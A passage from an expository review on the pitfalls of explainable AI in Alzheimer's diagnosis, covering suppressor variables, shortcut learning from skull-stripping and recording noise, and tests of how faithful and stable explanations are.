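A readable model can be as accurate as a black box and still mislead people about Alzheimer's disease. An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what the model computes, or it can accurately describe a computation that depends on something other than the disease. Building the explanation into the model mostly prevents unfaithfulness, although in a hybrid such as GL-ICNN a reader can check the sum but not how the networks produced the numbers in it. Neither built-in nor post-hoc explanations guarantee that the model relies on features related to the disease.

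*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference with two sets of features. One contains every feature that influences the model's output, which in a linear model means every feature with a nonzero weight. The other contains every feature with a statistical relationship to the diagnosis. Even for a perfect model, a feature in the first set may not be in the second, so a brain region with a large weight is not necessarily one that the disease affects, though people often assume it is.

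### A useful feature that is not a sign of disease

Suppose that a measurement *x*₁ combines a signal *s*, which reveals the diagnosis, with a disturbance *d*, which has nothing to do with it. Another measurement, *x*₂, contains only the disturbance:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces suppressor variables with an example that has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The suppressor variable is *x*₂, which is useless for diagnosis by itself. Subtracting it from *x*₁ gives *s*, the value that determines the diagnosis, so a model that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always right. The model's weights are 1 and −1, which makes the two measurements look equally important.

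Head size can do the same for the hippocampus. People with large heads tend to have large hippocampi, so the same volume can be normal in one person and shrunken in another. In a hypothetical clinic, the hippocampus averages 4.0 cubic centimetres in people with large heads and 3.0 in people with small heads. Alzheimer's patients have hippocampi 0.3 cubic centimetres smaller than the average for their head size, and healthy people have hippocampi 0.3 larger. Half of the patients and half of the healthy people have large heads, so head size is unrelated to the diagnosis.

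| Person | Hippocampal volume | Average for head size | Score (average minus volume) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, large head | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Patient, small head | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Healthy, large head | 4.3 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Healthy, small head | 3.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

The score separates patients from healthy people perfectly. Hippocampal volume alone cannot, because the patient with a large head has a larger hippocampus than the healthy person with a small head, so any single volume cutoff misclassifies at least one of the four people.

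Interventional SHAP would explain the first patient's score by comparing her values with the clinic's averages. Her hippocampus is 0.2 larger than the average of 3.5, which lowers her score by 0.2, and her head size raises it by 0.5. The explanation would list her large head as the main evidence for Alzheimer's and her hippocampus as evidence against it. Both numbers are true to the model, but a doctor who took them as facts about the disease would conclude that large heads are a warning sign and that this woman's hippocampus is healthy. An additive model would give the same two numbers, from one curve that rises with head size and another that falls with hippocampal volume.

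Suppressors are probably common in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs age as an input to determine whether a reading is high. PANIC's inputs may include suppressors too. If its most influential genetic variant affects brain volume early in development, the variant could help the model estimate the size of the hippocampus before any disease, even if carriers are no more likely to develop Alzheimer's. Suppression might also explain why PANIC gave one variant the opposite sign from earlier research, although chance is at least as likely.

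### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a more realistic version of the problem. Their two features contain random noise with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*, and only the first feature is related to the diagnosis. In the best possible classifier, the weights satisfy

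*w*₂ = −*c* (*s*₁/*s*₂) *w*₁

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in the informative feature is three times as large as in the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

| Method | What it does | Credits the suppressor? |
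|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients | Measures how fast the score changes with the feature | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | Removes the feature and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature among people and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Gives everyone the same value and averages the scores | Yes |
| SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients | Divides up or imitates the model's output | Yes |
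| Counterfactual | Finds the smallest change that alters the diagnosis | Yes |
| M-plot | Averages the scores of people who really have that value | No |
| FIRM | Measures how much those averages vary | No |
| Activation pattern | Measures how the feature varies with the score | No |

In the invented clinic, setting everyone's head size to large would produce an average score of 0.5, and setting it to small would produce −0.5, so a partial dependence plot would rise with head size. But among people who really have large heads, half are patients and half are healthy, so their average score is 0. The same is true of people with small heads, so an M-plot would be flat.

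The methods that give the suppressor no credit all use information about how the features vary together in real people, but observational SHAP also uses this information and still credits the suppressor. Head size alone is uninformative about the diagnosis but becomes informative once the volume is known, and Shapley values count both situations. Another version of Shapley values, which divides up the share of variation that the model explains, gave the suppressor zero when the group calculated it from one trained model, but not when they trained a new model for each set of features. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which adapt activation patterns to neural networks, also gave the suppressor no credit, but the analysis covered only linear models.

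Many tests of faithfulness work like pixel flipping. Shuffling head sizes in the invented clinic would give half the people the wrong size, and the model would misdiagnose half of those, so its accuracy would fall from 100% to about 75%. An explanation that identifies head size as important would rightly pass such a test, because the model does use head size. But the test cannot show whether head size is related to Alzheimer's.

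### Is the weight wrong?

A defender of readable models can reply that the weight on head size correctly describes the model, and that it is a mistake to read it as a description of the disease. If a clerk enters the wrong head size, the diagnosis may change, and an explanation that gave head size no weight would hide this from the doctor.

This is a good reply, and it limits what the suppressor problem proves. Wilming and colleagues present their example as refuting the view that linear models are easy to interpret, and cite Rudin among those who hold it. Her main claim, that people can follow how such a model reaches its prediction, remains true in the invented clinic. The example raises a more serious problem for checking a model's terms against medical knowledge. A neurologist who saw risk rising with head size might remove that feature as an obvious error, and the model would then misdiagnose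 at least a quarter of the people. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* argues for restraint in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses, and the danger of such corrections is a good reason for it.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship to the diagnosis. Applied to one feature at a time, this rule would exclude the marker from the earlier example, which indicates dementia in e4 carriers and good health in everyone else. Yet that marker is very informative once a doctor knows the patient's e4 status. The group acknowledges that its analysis leaves out interactions between features.

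### Attempts at a remedy

The activation pattern divides the covariance between a feature and the model's score by the variance of the score:

*pattern* = Cov(*feature*, *score*) / Var(*score*)

In the invented clinic, this is −1 for hippocampal volume and 0 for head size. People with higher scores have smaller hippocampi, but their heads are no larger or smaller. The original method was for linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends it to additive models, whose curves can also assign importance to suppressors. The extended method, PatternGAM, allows for nonlinear relationships between the features and the score.

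Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal for black boxes, where a feature's role can differ from patient to patient. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the black box for inputs close to the patient's, as LIME does.
2. Apply the linear model to real people in the training data, giving more weight to those who resemble the patient.
3. Calculate the activation pattern of each feature among these people, using the linear model's output as the score.

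The last step uses the linear model's output because the true diagnosis would explain the task instead of the black box. In tests on images with hidden shapes, PatternLocal generally located the informative pixels better than methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. Its results were mixed when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, where simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. In the published examples of brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, its maps followed the lesions more closely than LIME's.

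PatternLocal needs enough training data from people who resemble the patient. That could be a serious problem in a cohort of about a thousand people with a hundred features each, because few people in it will closely resemble any one patient. Gjølbye and colleagues also warn that the method can still mark the wrong features as important.

If researchers know about a suppressor, they can deal with it before training. Subtracting the average hippocampal volume for a person's head size from their measured volume would give the model *s* directly, and head size would no longer be needed. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a more general version of this idea, transforming the data to remove correlations between features. But a transformed feature may mix many measurements and be hard for doctors to name.

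### A network that may have learned the outline of the brain

A suppressor is legitimate evidence that readers misunderstand, whereas a shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the research data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut in a routine image-processing step. Skull-stripping software removes everything outside the brain from a scan, which leaves a sharp edge where the brain meets a black background.

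The researchers used 990 scans from 159 ADNI patients with Alzheimer's and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans together when splitting the data. They trained the same convolutional network design on whole-head scans and on skull-stripped scans. They also trained it on black-and-white versions of both, in which voxels brighter than a threshold were white and the rest black. These images preserve shapes but not the difference in shade between grey and white matter. For each type of image, they trained the network up to 30 times with different data splits and starting weights.

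| Images | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original shades | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points. Removing the shades of gray from the skull-stripped scans then lowered accuracy by 0 to 3.5 points. The low threshold keeps most of the tissue white, so the image is close to a filled silhouette of the brain, but the network was still 78.1% accurate on these images. The higher thresholds also show the ventricles and eventually the hippocampus.

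In skull-stripped scans, LRP heatmaps showed most of the evidence along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that skull-stripping had led the networks to use the brain's outline instead of more specific signs of Alzheimer's.

The black-and-white results show that shape is enough for about 80% accuracy, but a network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans could have reached the same accuracy by using shades of gray. That network's heatmaps suggest that it used the edge of the brain instead.

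It is less clear whether the outline is a shortcut. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so their shape is partly real evidence, though not specific to Alzheimer's. The outline also depends on where the skull-stripping software places the brain's edge, and the software could make different errors on shrunken brains. The experiment does not show whether the network relies on the shrinkage or on these errors. Testing the trained network on the same scans stripped with a different program would help, because the real shrinkage would remain but the first program's errors would not.

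### Why the heatmaps were not enough

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) showed that heatmaps can highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the network has learned anything from it. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a faint watermark, so a network could use the watermark as a shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

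The network trained with the shortcut had an AUC of 0.92 on similar photographs, but this dropped to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which clearly exposed the shortcut. The network trained on the evenly divided set scored about 0.89 on both.

The heatmaps largely failed to show whether a network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The group tested five kinds, including two versions of LRP, and measured how much importance each gave to the watermarked area compared with the whole image. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut during training explained at most 3%. Heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and a filter that detects edges gave similar pictures.

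The border of a stripped brain is such an edge, so heatmaps would probably highlight it even if the network relied on something else. Because all the stripped images have the same border, this could also explain why heatmaps for black-and-white stripped scans in Tinauer and colleagues' study resembled those for ordinary stripped scans (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) much more than heatmaps for whole-head scans did (0.08 to 0.23). The accuracy results are therefore the stronger evidence in the study. The overlap that Wang and colleagues found between heatmaps and known anatomy calls for similar caution, since the hippocampus and ventricles have visible edges too.

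Photographs of pets vary much more than aligned brain scans, so the exact percentages may not apply to MRI. But a heatmap that highlights a suspicious area should prompt further investigation.

Some shortcuts can be found without any explanation method. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection in which people describe a picture. A network trained on the silence left after all speech was cut out detected Alzheimer's with 98.9% accuracy. Another network, trained only on the participants' voices, classified the participants with 83.1% accuracy from the interviewer's voice.

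The recordings of patients and healthy people evidently had different background noise. After the group reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%. On silence from three other dementia data sets, accuracy was 57 to 61%.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the silence test on five speech data sets for other conditions and found that silence often worked as well as the full recording. For one data set, SHAP ranked loudness highest, which could easily depend on the microphone. After they equalised the loudness and retrained the model, it relied on features of the voice instead. This is a sensible use of a post-hoc explanation because it gave the researchers a specific suspicion to test.

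### Stable explanations

Another test of explanations is whether they stay the same across models. Guillén and Frias-Martinez trained four models on NACC data to diagnose people and four to predict their condition four years after the first visit, then compared the SHAP rankings. In their summary, they report correlations of 0.61 to 0.94 between the rankings for diagnosis and prognosis, but in their detailed results they list 0.91, 0.87, 0.61 and 0.39, with the lowest for normal cognition against MCI. Every feature that two models shared had the same sign in both. They conclude that SHAP explanations can be stable enough to give clinicians more reliable interpretations.

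Stability is worth measuring because a doctor can do little with reasons that change whenever the model is retrained, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. In the invented clinic, every accurate model would have to use head size, so SHAP would consistently rate it as important. Networks trained on the Pitt recordings would likewise keep picking up the background noise.

The NACC models had inputs of this kind. Some recorded which set of forms the research centre had used for a visit. Guillén and Frias-Martinez describe these as administrative artefacts whose stability reflects how the data were collected. Features they label genetic made up 15 to 35% of the total SHAP contribution in the models for prognosis. At least some of these record only whether a person's genetic data are available through a research consortium, which could depend on when the person joined or on whether a genetic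 study was looking for patients or controls.

The circular inputs further inflate the agreement. CDR ratings and questions about daily activities made up 56 to 89% of the total contribution across the eight models. Clinicians use this information to diagnose people at the first visit and again four years later, so both kinds of model partly recover the same rule. Under that rule, a worse memory rating will raise the predicted risk whatever the underlying disease, so the matching signs are unsurprising. A more informative test would compare the rankings again without these ratings, the form codes or the data-availability flags.

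Guillén and Frias-Martinez also found that some rankings disagreed. In the prognosis models, the ranking for separating normal cognition from Alzheimer's had a correlation of −0.14 with the ranking for separating normal cognition from MCI. They attribute this to the weak and varied signs of early disease, not to unstable explanations. They may be right, but no result could count against the explanations if agreement is taken as evidence that they are reliable and disagreement is attributed to the complexity of the disease.

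### When methods disagree

The same study shows how much the choice of method can matter. The researchers ranked features by permutation importance as well as SHAP, and repeated the comparison between diagnosis and prognosis.

| Models compared | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or Alzheimer's | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| Normal or MCI | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| MCI or Alzheimer's | 0.87 | −0.60 |
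| All three groups | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Someone using SHAP would conclude that the models for normal cognition or Alzheimer's rely on much the same evidence now and in four years, but someone using permutation importance would conclude the opposite. The permutation importance values may be based on only a few shared features, which would make them erratic. Also, SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, while permutation importance measures how much accuracy depends on it. If two features contain nearly the same information, each can move the predictions a lot, even though shuffling one may reduce accuracy only slightly.

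Two methods can therefore disagree without either being broken. But their disagreement means that a doctor who sees one ranking under the heading "most important features" has not been told what it measures.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared integrated gradients and SHAP on a network that detects dementia from speech transcripts. Among the 20 words with the strongest average effects according to integrated gradients, the two methods agreed on whether a word counted for or against dementia for 11, when about ten would be expected by chance. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.36. Some of this disagreement may come from the study design, because the integrated gradients were averaged over five trained networks and the SHAP values came from one.

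### Testing faithfulness in speech models

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also tested whether the highlighted words mattered to the network. They compared three models built on the same language model, BERT. The first receives the transcript plus a sentence about the patient's diagnosis, with the diagnosis left blank, and predicts the missing word. The second is an ordinary classifier that receives only the transcript. The third receives the same input as the first but classifies it in the ordinary way, which shows whether the added sentence itself makes a difference.

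The deletion test measured how far the predicted probability fell when the words that supposedly counted most towards dementia were hidden. The insertion test started with those words hidden and measured how far the probability rose when they were restored. Positive numbers mean the words had the effect the explanation attributed to them. The table shows the results for half of the ranked words.

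| Model | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | 82.9% | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Ordinary classifier | 80.8% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary classifier with added sentence | 80.8% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The most accurate model had the least faithful explanations. In the insertion test, restoring the words that supposedly indicated dementia moved its prediction away from dementia. The added sentence cannot be the only cause, since the third model had the same sentence and did much better on this test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that predictions made by filling in a blank may depend on combinations of words, which scoring each word separately cannot capture.

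The lead in accuracy amounts to only one more correct diagnosis per training run on a test set of 48 people, and the ordinary classifier had a slightly higher AUC. The study is therefore weak evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and faithfulness. Hiding half of the ranked words also creates transcripts unlike any the network was trained on, although insertion was already negative (−0.02) when the test used only 5% of those words.

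The highlighted words were little help to a clinician. "Reach" and "cookies", which come from describing the picture, counted towards dementia. "Okay" and "uh" counted strongly against it, although earlier research has linked fillers like "uh" to cognitive impairment. Even for the ordinary classifiers, passing the insertion test shows only that the network responded to the highlighted words, not that those words are signs of dementia.

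### Tests that would justify trust

The easiest way to test faithfulness for a single patient is to use the explanation to predict how the score will change when one measurement is replaced with a normal value, and then run the model with that value. The replacement must be plausible for the patient. The prediction is exact for an additive model but can be wrong with SHAP. In the earlier toy model, a patient with a small hippocampus and e4 had a Shapley value of 2.5 for the hippocampus, but replacing her hippocampal measurement with a normal one would lower her score by 3. Measuring these errors over several hundred patients would show how far a doctor could rely on the explanations.

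Researchers could test heatmaps by repeating the watermark experiment on brain scans. They would add a faint mark to 80% of patients' scans and 20% of controls' scans in one training set, to half of each group's scans in another, and to none in a third. They would then produce heatmaps of the same marked scans for all the trained networks. A trustworthy method should give the mark much more importance in the network that learned to depend on it. The same scans could test PANIC's prototypes or GL-ICNN's patches, whose contributions should respond to the mark mainly in that network. The comparison should include an edge-detection filter, because a heatmap method that does no better than the filter has not been shown to reveal anything about the network.

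Tests for shortcuts should start with inputs that contain as little information about the disease as possible. For speech, these are the silent parts of recordings. For tables, they could be form codes, research sites and a list of which tests are missing, without any results. With 100 test participants, half of them patients, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 40 and 60%. A model that scores 80% on these inputs is using a difference in how the data were collected or in who received which tests. A more complete model trained on the same people could use that difference too, whether it is an explainable boosting machine (EBM) or a black box.

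A report on either kind of model could help readers identify suppressors by printing two numbers beside each feature. The first would be the change in the score when only that feature changes. The second would be the activation pattern, which shows whether people with higher scores have more or less of the feature. For head size in the invented clinic, the numbers would be 1 and 0, so a doctor could see that the model uses head size only to interpret something else. Neither number alone would reveal an interaction that reverses direction between groups, so researchers would also need to calculate the activation pattern within groups such as e4 carriers and non-carriers.

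The hardest claim to test is that an explanation shows what is wrong with a particular patient, because the test requires a measurement that the model never received. Researchers could take people who have had both an MRI and a tau PET scan, generate a heatmap for each MRI diagnosis, and compare it with that patient's tau scan and with the tau scans of other patients at the same stage. A method that highlights the hippocampus in everyone would match all these tau scans about equally well. Only a better match with the patient's own scan would suggest that the heatmap contains information about that patient's disease. The test should include people like the 89-year-old man, whose hippocampus had shrunk although his tau scan was unremarkable, because a heatmap that showed only typical Alzheimer's would be most misleading for them.
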